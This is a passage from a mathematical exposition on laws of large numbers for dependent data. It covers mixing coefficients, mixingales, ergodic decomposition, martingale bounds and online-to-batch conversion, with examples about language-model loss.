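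- The β coefficient splits the past into separate cases $A_i$ and the future into separate cases $B_j$, and takes the largest possible value of $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|P(A_i \text{ and } B_j) - P(A_i)P(B_j)|$. It is how far full knowledge of the past moves the probabilities of the future, on average over pasts. Proofs about learning often use β because it lets them treat well-separated blocks of a sequence as nearly independent.

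A process is α-mixing if $\alpha(m)$ tends to zero as the gap $m$ grows, and β-mixing and φ-mixing are defined the same way. Since $2\alpha(m) \le \beta(m) \le \phi(m)$ at every gap, φ-mixing implies β-mixing, which implies α-mixing. Probabilists also call α-mixing "strong mixing", although it is the weakest of the three conditions.

The coefficients are easy to compute for a simple weather model. Suppose each day is sunny or rainy, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. In the long run half the days are sunny, and two days $m$ apart match with probability $(1+0.8^m)/2$. Bradley notes that for a Markov chain, a process whose future depends on the past only through the present state, we need only compare the states at the two ends of the gap. This gives $\alpha(m) = 0.8^m/4$ and $\beta(m) = \phi(m) = 0.8^m/2$, so α is about 0.027 at ten days. More generally,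 a stationary Markov chain with finitely many states mixes exponentially fast by all three measures if it can reach every state from every other and is not periodic.

φ and α part ways when rare events matter. If an event of probability 0.001 makes an otherwise very unlikely future event certain, that pair pushes φ almost to 1 but adds at most 0.001 to α. An autoregressive series with bell-curve noise and positive $\varphi$ is an example. After a sufficiently enormous value today, the value in $m$ days is still enormous, which would otherwise be almost impossible. So φ equals 1 at every gap, while α and β fade exponentially.

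If the data are mixing, so are the losses, because a function of the observations cannot create dependence that the observations lack. If a language model sees at most $w$ earlier tokens, the α coefficient of its losses at gap $m$ is at most the text's coefficient $\alpha(m-w)$. The bound gives no information for gaps shorter than the context.

### Mixingales

An average can converge without any mixing. Let $X_t = X_{t-1}/2 + e_t$, where $e_t$ is 0 or 1/2 by a fair toss. The binary digits of $X_t$ after the point are the tosses in reverse order, starting with the latest. The toss at time $t$ is therefore digit $m+1$ of $X_{t+m}$, so $\alpha(m)$ is 1/4 for every $m$. Yet the correlation between observations $k$ steps apart is $2^{-k}$, so the average of $n$ observations has about the same variance as the average of $n/3$ independent ones.

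What fades in this series is the predictability of the mean. McLeish (1975), in *Invariance Principles for Dependent Variables*, turned this into a definition. Take observations with mean zero, let $E_j$ be the expected value given the information available at time $j$, and let $\|\cdot\|_2$ be the root mean square. The sequence is a mixingale if there are numbers $\psi_k$ tending to zero such that, for all $i$ and $k$,

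$$\|E_{i-k}X_i\|_2 \le \psi_k \quad\text{and}\quad \|X_i - E_{i+k}X_i\|_2 \le \psi_{k+1}.$$

Under the left-hand condition, a forecast made $k$ steps ahead is hardly better than guessing the mean when $k$ is large. Under the other condition, the value is almost known $k$ steps afterwards, which holds automatically if $X_i$ is observed at time $i$. In an autoregressive series with mean zero, the forecast is $\varphi^k X_{i-k}$, so $\psi_k = \sigma|\varphi|^k$. A martingale difference has expected value zero given everything before it, so it meets the left-hand condition with a bound of zero for every $k \ge 1$.

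McLeish also proved the link from mixing to mixingales:

$$\|E_{i-k}X_i\|_2 \le 2(\sqrt2+1)\,\alpha(k)^{1/2-1/r}\,\big(E|X_i|^r\big)^{1/r}, \qquad r > 2.$$

The exponent on $\alpha(k)$ depends on how heavy the tails are. With $\alpha(k) = 0.0001$, the factor containing α is 0.01 for bounded observations ($r = \infty$) and 0.1 for observations with finite moments only up to the fourth ($r = 4$).

### Laws for data that are neither independent nor identical

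Later laws show the same tradeoff between tails and dependence. In a companion paper of 1975, McLeish proved a strong law for α-mixing sequences whose distributions may change. If $E|X_i|^r$ stays bounded for some $r > 1$, and $\alpha(m)$ falls slightly faster than $m^{-r/(r-1)}$, then $A_n$ minus the average of the means tends to zero with probability one. The threshold is $m^{-2}$ for bounded variances ($r = 2$), but $m^{-11}$ for $r = 1.1$, which is close to requiring exponential decay.

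Andrews (1988), in *Laws of Large Numbers for Dependent Non-Identically Distributed Random Variables*, removed the rate for the weak law. The observations need only form a mixingale, with mean absolute value in place of root mean square, and satisfy uniform integrability, a condition on tails. The $\psi_k$ can tend to zero as slowly as they like. The proof splits each observation into $M$ pieces of news and a remainder:

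$$X_t = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(E_{t-k}X_t - E_{t-k-1}X_t\big) + E_{t-M}X_t.$$

For fixed $k$, the pieces are martingale differences, and their average tends to zero. The remainder is small once $M$ is large, by the definition of a mixingale.

The conditions for the strong law proved harder to relax. Hansen (1991), in *Strong Laws for Dependent Heterogeneous Processes*, found McLeish's rate unsettling for economics, where stock returns may have infinite variance and some models have long memory. His alternative required only decay like $m^{-2}$, however close $r$ is to 1. The next year he published an erratum, because one lemma had used an inequality that fails for moments below the second. The result for mixing sequences relies on the lemma in that range, and with the corrected lemma the same argument gives roughly McLeish's rate.

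The paper also covers near-epoch dependence, in which the values of some mixing process at nearby times almost completely determine each observation. The binary series above is an example, since the last $m$ tosses determine $X_t$ to within $2^{-m}$.

Davidson (1993) and de Jong (1995) extended Andrews's weak law to observations whose typical size grows over time, without weakening the requirement on dependence. Veretennikov's *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proposed three weak laws for weakly dependent variables with different distributions, some of which may have infinite expectations.

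### Hansen's weak law and its proof

Hansen (2019), in *A Weak Law of Large Numbers Under Weak Mixing*, replaced the requirement that the mixing coefficients tend to zero with the requirement that they average to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n \alpha_n(m) \to 0.$$

The subscript is there because the theorem covers arrays, in which each sample size $n$ has its own row of $n$ observations and its own coefficients. The only other assumption is uniform integrability on average.

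Hansen borrowed the name "weak mixing" from the theory of stationary processes, where three conditions differ in how $P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)$ must behave as the gap between two events grows. Ergodicity requires the differences to average to zero, weak mixing requires their absolute values to average to zero, and strong mixing requires the differences themselves to vanish. So strong mixing implies weak mixing, which implies ergodicity. A sentence in section 2 of Hansen's paper has this order backwards, although the introduction has it right. The reverse implications fail. Hansen cites examples by R. V. Chacon and Shizuo Kakutani that are weakly but not strongly mixing. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is ergodic but not weakly mixing, because its differences alternate between 1/4 and −1/4, so they average to zero but their absolute values average to 1/4.

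For a single sequence, the averaged condition is no more general than requiring the mixing coefficients to tend to zero. Lovas (2025), in *Transition of α-mixing in Random Iterations with Applications in Queuing Theory*, points out that these coefficients never increase with the gap, because events beyond a longer gap are also events beyond a shorter one. The average of a sequence that never increases tends to zero only if the sequence itself does. Because the coefficients never increase, no process can have those in one of Hansen's illustrations, which equal 1 at gaps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and zero elsewhere.

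The gain is real for arrays. Hansen's other example is $X_{nt} = e_t + e_{t-q(n)}$, where the $e_t$ are i.i.d. and the lag $q(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $q(n) = \sqrt n$, then at $n = 10{,}000$ each observation shares a noise term with the one 100 steps before it. The dependence reaches further in each row, so the coefficients do not vanish uniformly over rows as the gap grows. But the lag is a shrinking fraction of the row length, here 1%, and the average over gaps tends to zero. The restriction on $q(n)$ matters because more observations add little when the dependence stretches in proportion to $n$. For example, measuring one afternoon's temperature every second instead of every minute multiplies $n$ by 60, but it also stretches the dependence over 60 times as many steps, so the extra readings soon add almost nothing.

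The proof needs only three steps. Assume that all means are zero, and fix a small $\varepsilon > 0$.

1. **Truncate.** Choose a cutoff $B$ so large that the values beyond it contribute at most $\varepsilon/4$ to the average of $E|X_{nt}|$, for every $n$. Split each observation into a part $W_t$ made from values of size up to $B$ and a part $Z_t$ made from the rest, and subtract from each its own mean. The average of the $Z_t$ then has expected absolute value at most $\varepsilon/2$.
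2. **Bound the covariances.** Each $W_t$ has size at most $2B$. A standard inequality states that two variables of size at most $c$ have covariance at most $4c^2$ times the α coefficient at their gap, so $|E[W_tW_j]| \le 16B^2\alpha_n(|t-j|)$.
3. **Average.** Put these bounds into the variance formula, with α in place of the correlations:

$$E\big[\overline W_n^2\big] \le 16B^2\Big(\frac{1}{4n} + \frac2n\sum_{m=1}^{n-1}\alpha_n(m)\Big).$$

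The right-hand side tends to zero because the coefficients average to zero. So for large $n$, the average of the $W_t$ has expected absolute value at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the whole average at most $\varepsilon$.

The weak law then follows by Markov's inequality. The bound in the second step can be exact. For example, if sunny days count as 1 and rainy days as −1, then $c = 1$, and the bound $4 \times 0.8^m/4 = 0.8^m$ equals the covariance.

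### What uniform integrability rules out

Truncation works only if one cutoff serves every sample size. Hansen's condition requires that

$$\lim_{B\to\infty}\ \sup_n\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n E\big[|X_{nt}|\,\mathbf 1(|X_{nt}|>B)\big] = 0,$$

where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It rules out a mean that comes from ever rarer and ever larger values.

Suppose round $n$ of a lottery pays $n^2$ with probability $1/n^2$ and nothing otherwise, independently of other rounds. The expected payout is 1 in every round, but the expected number of wins over all rounds is about 1.64. So with probability one the wins eventually stop, and the average payout tends to 0 instead of 1. The rounds are already independent, so no stricter limit on dependence would prevent this. Uniform integrability fails because, for any cutoff $B$, the entire mean comes from payouts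 above $B$ once $n$ exceeds $\sqrt B$.

A bounded moment of any order $r > 1$ rules out such cases, since values above $B$ contribute at most $E|X|^r/B^{r-1}$ to the mean. Bounded losses always satisfy the condition. Because the condition is an average over observations, it still holds when a vanishing fraction of them have much heavier tails, as long as their mean absolute values stay bounded.

The condition is not enough for a strong law. The earlier independent sequence, with rare jumps of size $n$ that occur with probability $1/(n \log n)$, satisfies the condition because the mean size of an observation is $1/\log n$. The sequence obeys the weak law but not the strong law. McLeish's theorem does not apply to it because every moment of order above 1 grows without limit.

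### Where mixing comes from

Nobody can compute α for most real processes, so proofs usually derive mixing from the way the process is generated. Lovas does this for a queue with one server. The next customer's waiting time is this customer's waiting time plus service time, minus the time until the next arrival, or zero if the result is negative. Waiting times are not stationary, because the queue starts empty and the distribution of service times may change.

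Once the queue empties, its earlier waiting times no longer affect later ones. If a second queue restarts from a fixed state at some moment and then has the same arrivals and service times, the two waiting times stay equal once they meet. Lovas proves that, for any $m$ below $n$, the waiting times' α coefficient at gap $n$ is at most the inputs' coefficient at gap $m+1$ plus the largest probability that the queues still differ after $n-m$ steps.

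Waiting times obey laws of large numbers when the service times are bounded, arrivals are independent and slow enough on average, and sufficiently long gaps between arrivals sometimes occur. The weak law holds if the service times are α-mixing, however slowly their mixing coefficients decay. The strong law also holds if the coefficients fall at least as fast as $n^{-\kappa}$ for some $\kappa > 1$. This mild rate is enough because waiting times have finite moments of every order, and McLeish's exponent $r/(r-1)$ approaches 1 as $r$ grows.

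Other work assumes that dependence fades. In *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series*, Shi and Shah (2026) test whether one series helps to predict another when the distributions may drift. In one application, they test whether a diabetic patient's physical activity helps to predict the next change in blood glucose. Their proof needs an average of products of squared prediction errors to settle near its expected value, so they assume that the covariance between two such products tends to zero as the gap between them grows, uniformly over time. They need no rate, because if $g(k)$ bounds the size of the covariances at gap $k$, the variance of an average of $n$ terms is at most $\frac1n\big(g(0) + 2\sum_{k<n} g(k)\big)$, which tends to zero whenever $g(k)$ does.

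We cannot confirm this assumption from one patient's readings. When the distributions may change over time, the covariance between Monday's and Tuesday's noon readings is specific to those two times, and the data contain only one observation of each.

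## When can one long sequence stand in for the whole process?

One patient's readings form a single trajectory, meaning one unbroken sequence from a process. The trajectory's sample average is an average over time, while the expected value is an average over all the sequences the process could have produced. Nineteenth-century physicists faced the same difference when they wanted to replace the long-run average of one gas with an average over every state the gas could be in. Their assumption that the two averages agree is called the ergodic hypothesis.

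### Birkhoff's theorem

In 1931 George David Birkhoff proved that time averages of a stationary process always converge. Let $f$ be any function of the observations from time $t$ onwards, provided that $E|f|$ is finite. With probability one,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(X_t, X_{t+1},\dots) \;\to\; E[f \mid \mathcal I].$$

The theorem holds however strongly the observations depend on each other, but the right-hand side may be random. The symbol $\mathcal I$ stands for the invariant events, the facts about an infinite sequence whose truth doesn't change when we delete its first observation. For example, "the long-run frequency of heads is 0.3" is an invariant event, but "the first toss is heads" is not. The limit is the expected value of $f$ given which invariant events occur.

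A stationary process is ergodic if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. Knowing which invariant events hold then adds no information, so the time average of $f$ converges to the constant $E[f]$. If some invariant event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, let $f$ be 1 when the event holds and 0 otherwise. Because $f$ never changes along a sequence, its time average is 1 for some sequences and 0 for others. Steinwart and colleagues state that a stationary process obeys the strong law for every function with a finite mean exactly when it is ergodic.

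The condition must hold for every function because it can hold for some and fail for others. In the earlier process whose observations all have size 1 or all have size 3, the average observation tends to its expected value, but the average squared error does not. The condition must also include functions of several neighbouring observations. Suppose that one toss decides between a sequence of fair coin tosses and the strictly alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The long-run frequency of 1s is 1/2 in both cases, but the long-run frequency of two equal values in a row is 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second.

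### Two coins

Suppose we pick one of two coins at random, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7, and toss it forever, scoring 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The process is stationary, and every toss has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. But the average score converges to 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which coin we picked, and never to the mean of 0.5.

Two tosses both land heads with probability $(0.3^2+0.7^2)/2 = 0.29$. Their covariance is therefore $0.29 - 0.25 = 0.04$ and their correlation is $0.04/0.25 = 0.16$, however far apart they are. The tosses of either coin are independent, so all of this correlation comes from our not knowing which coin it is. Putting it into the variance formula gives

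$$\mathrm{Var}(A_n) = 0.04 + \frac{0.21}{n}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.25}{0.04+0.21/n} < 6.25.$$

Ten tosses give as much information about the overall mean as 4.1 independent observations, a hundred give the equivalent of 5.9, and no number of tosses gives the equivalent of more than 6.25. But the same tosses can estimate the bias of the coin in use precisely, since the average of 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.0046 around that bias.

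### The ergodic decomposition

By a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, every stationary process is, like the two-coin process, a mixture of ergodic processes, called its components. One component is picked at random, and it then generates the whole sequence.

The frequencies in a sequence determine its ergodic component. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) describes the construction for observations with finitely many possible values. In almost every sequence, each finite block of values, such as "heads, heads, tails", has a limiting frequency. Together these frequencies define a stationary ergodic process. Averaging these processes over all sequences gives back the original process, and this decomposition is unique.

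The components have to be stationary for the decomposition to be useful. Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider a fair coin and treat each infinite sequence of results as a separate component. An observer learns more about which sequence it is only by recording past tosses, and this never helps to predict the next one.

De Finetti's theorem covers a special case. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, so its components are the simplest possible. If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, for example, a particular run of $n$ tosses with $h$ heads has probability

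$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}},$$

and the chance of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 14 heads in 20 tosses it is 15/22, or about 0.68. (Al-Najjar and Shmaya print the denominator as $n+1$, which would make heads certain on the first toss.)

De Finetti's theorem fails for short sequences. Two balls drawn without replacement from a box with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but their colours have correlation −1, and a mixture of i.i.d. sequences can't have negative correlations.

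### Markov chains

A closed class of a Markov chain is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Suppose we choose one of two towns by a fair toss and record its weather forever. In the coastal town, as in the earlier weather model, each day matches the last with probability 0.9, and half of all days are sunny. In the desert town, the next day is sunny with probability 0.98 after a sunny day and 0.18 after a rainy one, and 90% of days are sunny. The chain has four states, and each town's two states form a closed class. Averaged over the toss, each day is sunny with probability 0.7, but the share of sunny days in a record tends to 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the town.

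The record need not start inside a class. If a traveller spends a few days on the road before settling in one of the towns, the process isn't stationary, but the average still tends to the value for that town. The lecture chapter *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* proves the decomposition for this wider family of processes, whose distributions only have to settle on average.

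A Markov chain with finitely many states and a single closed class is ergodic, even if the effect of its starting state never fades. The simplest example is a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. It is not mixing, but its average over $n$ steps differs from 1/2 by at most $1/(2n)$. After 10,001 steps the error is about 0.00005, a hundredth of the standard deviation of the average of the same number of fair coin tosses.

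*Spectroscopic classification of non-ergodic populations* (2025) points out that a chain's distribution after $t$ steps converges only if the chain is not periodic, but its time averages converge either way. Textbooks on Markov chains often reserve "ergodic" for chains that meet both conditions, a usage under which the alternating chain is not ergodic.

### Why the theorem gives no rate

Birkhoff's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no general rate exists. Ulrich Krengel proved in 1978 that for any ergodic system and any given rate, there is a function whose time averages converge more slowly than that rate. *Slow convergence of Birkhoff ergodic averages* (Ryzhikov, 2025) gives a short construction.

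Suppose a loss averages 2 bits, and its average over 1,000 steps is nearly always very close to 2. If we set the loss to 0 during stretches of a million steps that together fill 1% of the time, the expected loss falls to about 1.98. But almost every window of 1,000 steps lies either wholly outside these stretches, where its average is still about 2, or wholly inside one, where it is 0. So nearly every 1,000-step average differs from the expected loss by about 0.02 bits or more. Repeating the change with much longer windows, much longer stretches and smaller shares of the time produces errors at later and later times. A standard lemma guarantees that suitable stretches exist in any ergodic process that does not just repeat a cycle.

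A slow function exists even for independent coin tosses, because it may depend on the entire sequence. If $f$ depends on only one toss at a time, the variance of its average is $\sigma^2/n$ as usual.

*The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows* (2026) proves that, for ergodic systems in continuous time, averages can converge at speeds ranging from order $1/t$, the fastest possible, to arbitrarily slow, depending on the function being averaged. *Optimal rates of uniform convergence for weighted Birkhoff averages* (2026) notes that getting an explicit rate requires restricting attention to specific systems. Bounds on mixing coefficients are one such restriction.

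### A switch once in a billion steps

Suppose that someone swaps the two coins at each step with probability one in a billion. The process becomes ergodic because it uses each coin half the time in the long run, and the average tends to 0.5 in every sequence.

In a million tosses, however, the probability of a swap is less than 0.001. The probability of any event in those tosses therefore differs by less than 0.001 between this process and the one that never swaps, so a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time can detect the difference at most 5.1% of the time. Both processes nearly always produce a million tosses that average about 0.3 or about 0.7, although the swapping process's average converges to 0.5 in the long run. Longer sequences from the swapping process give a better estimate of that overall mean only when they are long enough to include many swaps. A million tosses are worth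 about 6 independent observations, and a trillion are worth about 6,250.

The problem is general. Loh (2024), in *Approximation with ergodic processes and testability*, proved that for any stationary process and any finite stretch of time, some mixing process agrees with it throughout that stretch with probability as close to 1 as we like, and so does some non-ergodic process. So no test of ergodicity can detect a violation more often than it raises false alarms, however many observations it uses. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) describes the same obstacle by noting that every stationary process is a limit of ergodic ones, just as the two-coin process is the limit of swapping processes as the swaps become rarer.

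Additional assumptions can make a test possible. For example, an analyst who knows the transition probabilities of a Markov process can check whether their long-run averages depend on the starting state. Data can also settle the easier question of which component a sequence came from. If the possible components form a list, a rule based on the first $t$ observations eventually picks the right one with probability one. An analyst can thus learn from a long run of tosses which coin is in use, but not whether it will stay in use.

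### Judging a learner by the component it is in

Valadier (2001) observes that a trajectory stays in one ergodic class, so someone who sees only that trajectory might as well be watching an ergodic process. Learning theory can use this idea by changing the learner's goal.

The usual requirement, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is that with enough data the learner's expected error be below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, points out that learners can't meet this requirement for exchangeable data in general. If the first observation is random and every later one is a copy of it, the learner sees the correct answer for a single input $x$ and learns nothing about any other. But it will never meet any other input, so Pestov instead measures the expected error on the next observation given the observations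 so far, which is zero in this example.

Pestov proved that if a class of models is learnable from i.i.d. data, it is learnable in this predictive sense from every exchangeable sequence. The required sample is larger because the proof applies the i.i.d. guarantee with error $\varepsilon/2$ and failure probability $\delta\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For classifiers with VC dimension 10, meaning that 10 is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way, Pestov's formulas require about 6,200 i.i.d. examples or about 14,000 exchangeable ones to reach an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

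Pestov asked whether the increase was necessary. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, showed that it disappears if the target is the expected loss in the component that generated the data. They require that

$$P\Big(\sup_{f}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n f(X_t) - E[f\mid\mathcal I]\Big| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \delta$$

for every sample size above some threshold, where $f$ ranges over the losses of the models in the class. If one threshold works for every component, it works for any mixture of them. The proof takes one line: the probability of failure is at most $\delta$ in each component, so its average over components is at most $\delta$ too.

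Pestov's target is harder to reach because the learner doesn't know the component and has to allow for that. The target also changes from day to day. On the coast, the probability of sun tomorrow is 0.9 after a sunny day and 0.1 after a rainy one, so a model that does well tomorrow may do badly the day after. The expected loss in the component stays fixed, and it equals the long-run average of the expected losses on all future days.

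The new target also lets us use theorems that assume mixing. If a process has components with probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, its β coefficient never falls below $\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, which is 1/2 for the two-coin process. For a coin with a uniformly random bias, the coefficient is 1 at every gap, the largest possible value, even though the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed. A bound that uses the β coefficient of the whole process is useless here, but one that uses the coefficients of the components works as well as for independent data.

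Requiring a common threshold is a restriction, because ergodicity alone does not guarantee one. Processes that swap coins once in a thousand steps, once in a million, once in a billion and so on are all ergodic, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. Shalizi and Kontorovich therefore require a shared bound on how slowly the components' β coefficients can fade.

Forecasts of the next observation can also improve. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that a forecaster who knows the full mixture and updates by Bayes' rule eventually forecasts almost as well as someone who knows the component, except in a vanishing fraction of periods. This is difficult because after $n$ observations the forecaster has seen only one history of length $n$. They also show that in some processes the exceptional periods keep occurring forever.

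### Which target does a user need?

The component is the right target when the model will keep being used on the sequence it was trained on, as with a glucose forecast for one patient or a fault detector on one machine. Shalizi and Kontorovich credit Norbert Wiener with a similar argument from 1956 about weather forecasting. There is only one atmosphere to forecast, so the average over other possible atmospheres is of no interest.

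The average over components is the right target when we will apply the model to new sequences, such as new patients. Then the number of sequences matters more than their length. The table gives standard deviations for four ways to collect 10,000 tosses, choosing a coin afresh for each sequence.

| Data | Error for the overall mean of 0.5 | Error for one sequence's own coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sequence of 10,000 tosses | 0.200 | 0.005 |
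| 100 sequences of 100 | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 sequences of 10 | 0.008 | 0.145 |
| 10,000 sequences of 1 | 0.005 | 0.458 |

The choice of target can also change which model is best. Suppose the data are one long sequence from the 0.7 coin. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss, against 1 bit for a model that always says 0.5, and this difference remains however long the sequence continues. On new sequences, the first model's average loss is 0.88 bits per toss with that coin and 1.37 with the other. These average to 1.13, so the model that always says 0.5 is better.

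A model that reads the earlier tosses can do well by both standards. One such model starts with equal belief in the two coins and updates by Bayes' rule. It gives any sequence at least half the probability that the right coin gives it, so its total loss is at most one bit higher, however long the sequence. Over 1,000 tosses its expected loss is about 0.882 bits per toss with either coin. But nobody could learn to build this model from one long sequence, because a sequence from the 0.7 coin contains no evidence that the 0.3 coin exists.

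## What holds for any sequence, however dependent?

Mixing and ergodicity are properties of a whole process, and no single trajectory can confirm them. One law of large numbers requires neither. It compares the loss at each step with the loss expected at that step given everything that came before, rather than comparing the average loss with one expected value.

### Martingale differences

Let $\ell_t$ be a model's loss on observation $X_t$. Its conditional loss is $c_t = E[\ell_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}]$, the expected loss given the earlier observations. The difference $d_t = \ell_t - c_t$ is the part of the loss that the past could not predict. Given the past, its expected value is zero, so it is a martingale difference. (A martingale is a running total of such differences, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.)

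Martingale differences can depend on each other strongly. In the earlier process whose observations all have size 1 or all have size 3, every observation is a martingale difference, although the first one reveals the size of all the others. But if their variances are finite, martingale differences are always uncorrelated. For $s < t$ we already know $d_s$ at step $t-1$, so

$$E[d_s d_t] = E\big[d_s\,E[d_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}]\big] = E[d_s \cdot 0] = 0.$$

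The cross terms in the variance formula therefore vanish, just as they do for independent data. If no $d_t$ has variance above $\sigma^2$, the average of the $d_t$ has variance at most $\sigma^2/n$, and by Chebyshev's inequality it tends to zero. The process need not be stationary, ergodic or mixing.

The strong form also holds, again under Kolmogorov's condition on the variances. Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric Inference for Ergodic, Stationary Time Series*, credit the version for bounded differences to Paul Lévy.

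### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Suppose that, given the past, each loss lies in an interval of width $\Delta$. The interval may move from step to step. Then

$$P\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n c_t - \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell_t \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\Delta^2}\Big),$$

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. For $\Delta = 1$ this is the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality for independent values, so dependence costs nothing.

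This proof multiplies bounds for the individual steps, whereas the variance argument added variances. For any $\lambda > 0$, a standard lemma bounds the expected value of $e^{-\lambda d_t}$ given the past by $e^{\lambda^2\Delta^2/8}$. Applying the lemma to each step, from the last back to the first, bounds the expected value of $e^{-\lambda(d_1+\dots+d_n)}$ by $e^{n\lambda^2\Delta^2/8}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $d_1+\dots+d_n \le -n\varepsilon$ is then at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2\Delta^2/8}$, and $\lambda = 4\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ minimizes this bound.

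Setting the bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million tokens, a range of 10 bits and $\delta = 0.05$, we can say with 95% confidence that the average conditional loss is at most 0.012 bits above the average loss. A two-sided interval needs a margin of 0.014 bits.

A range of 10 bits is too narrow for a real language model. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, at least one token has a probability of 1/50,000 or less, and so a loss of at least 15.6 bits, while a token with a probability near 1 has a loss near zero. A common remedy, also useful for proving token-level guarantees for language models, is to blend the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. With a weight of 1% on the uniform distribution, no token has a loss above 22.3 bits, and the blend adds at most 0.015 bits to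 the loss on any token. The margin for a million tokens is then 0.027 bits.

### What the average loss approaches

The law guarantees that the average loss approaches the average conditional loss over the contexts that occurred. It gives no information about other contexts, because changing the model's predictions there would change neither average.

The two-coin process shows the difference between this target and the expected loss. The earlier model, which always gives heads a probability of 0.7, has an expected loss of 1.13 bits per toss overall but 0.88 with the 0.7 coin. The conditional loss at the first toss is 1.13, because the coin is still unknown. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin are 878 to 1, and the conditional loss is very close to 0.88. After 10,000 tosses of that coin, the average loss and the average conditional loss are both about 0.88. The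 Azuma–Hoeffding margin is 0.015 bits, while the expected loss of the whole process is 0.24 bits higher than either average.

In extreme cases the law is true but useless. If we toss a coin once and copy the result forever, every loss after the first equals its conditional loss. The average loss and the average conditional loss then agree almost exactly, but we learn nothing after the first result.

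Nobody can compute a model's average conditional loss on real text, because that requires the true probabilities of the next token. But the law also applies to the difference between two models' losses, so it can help compare them. If both models' losses lie between 0 and 22.3 bits, the difference has a range of 44.6 bits, and the margin for a million tokens is 0.055 bits. If one model's average loss on those tokens is 0.1 bits lower, then with 95% confidence its average conditional loss over the same contexts is lower too.

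### Learning only from the past

The step $E[d_t \mid \text{past}] = 0$ requires that the model's prediction at step $t$ not depend on $X_t$ or anything later. Suppose we toss a fair coin 20 times and treat each of the 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 guesses as a model. Every model has a conditional error rate of 1/2 at every step. But once we have seen the tosses, we can pick the one model that guessed them all correctly, and its average error is zero. A model chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing them all. Choosing a model after seeing the data requires a uniform law.

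The proof also works if the model changes at every step, provided that each version depends only on earlier observations. When a language model makes a single pass through a corpus, its loss on each batch meets this condition if it is measured before the model trains on that batch. A second pass breaks the condition because the model has already trained on every batch. Adjusting a model after seeing its test loss and then reporting its loss on the same test data also breaks it.

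### From online learning to a single model

An online learner updates its model after every observation. Let $f_t$ be the model it builds from the first $t-1$ observations and scores on the $t$-th. The martingale law shows that the learner's running average loss is a fair measure of how well these successive models predicted, but a user often wants to keep a single model.

For independent, identically distributed data, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, derive one with hardly any extra work. The next observation is independent of the past, so the conditional loss of $f_t$ is its expected loss $R(f_t)$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

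$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n R(f_t) \le \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(f_t, X_t) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a learner misclassifies 12% of 10,000 examples as it learns, its successive models have an average expected error of at most 13.2%, with 95% confidence. A model picked at random from the sequence therefore has at most this expected error on average. If the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the same weighted average of their losses, then averaging all the models' predictions gives an expected loss no higher than the models' average. For other losses, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure each model's loss on the examples that came after it, add a penalty that is larger when fewer such examples remain, and keep the model with the lowest total.

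This technique is called online-to-batch conversion. Its proof uses the learner's regret instead of the number of models the learner could have chosen, which a uniform law must take into account. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed model on the same sequence. Some online learners keep it below a multiple of $\sqrt n$ against every fixed model on every sequence, so their regret per step goes to zero as $n$ grows.

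### Online-to-batch conversion for dependent data

With dependent data, the conditional loss of $f_t$ at the next step no longer equals its expected loss under the stationary distribution. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open whether the conversion still works for mixing data. In *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, Agarwal and Duchi (2011) proved that it works if the learner changes its model slowly.

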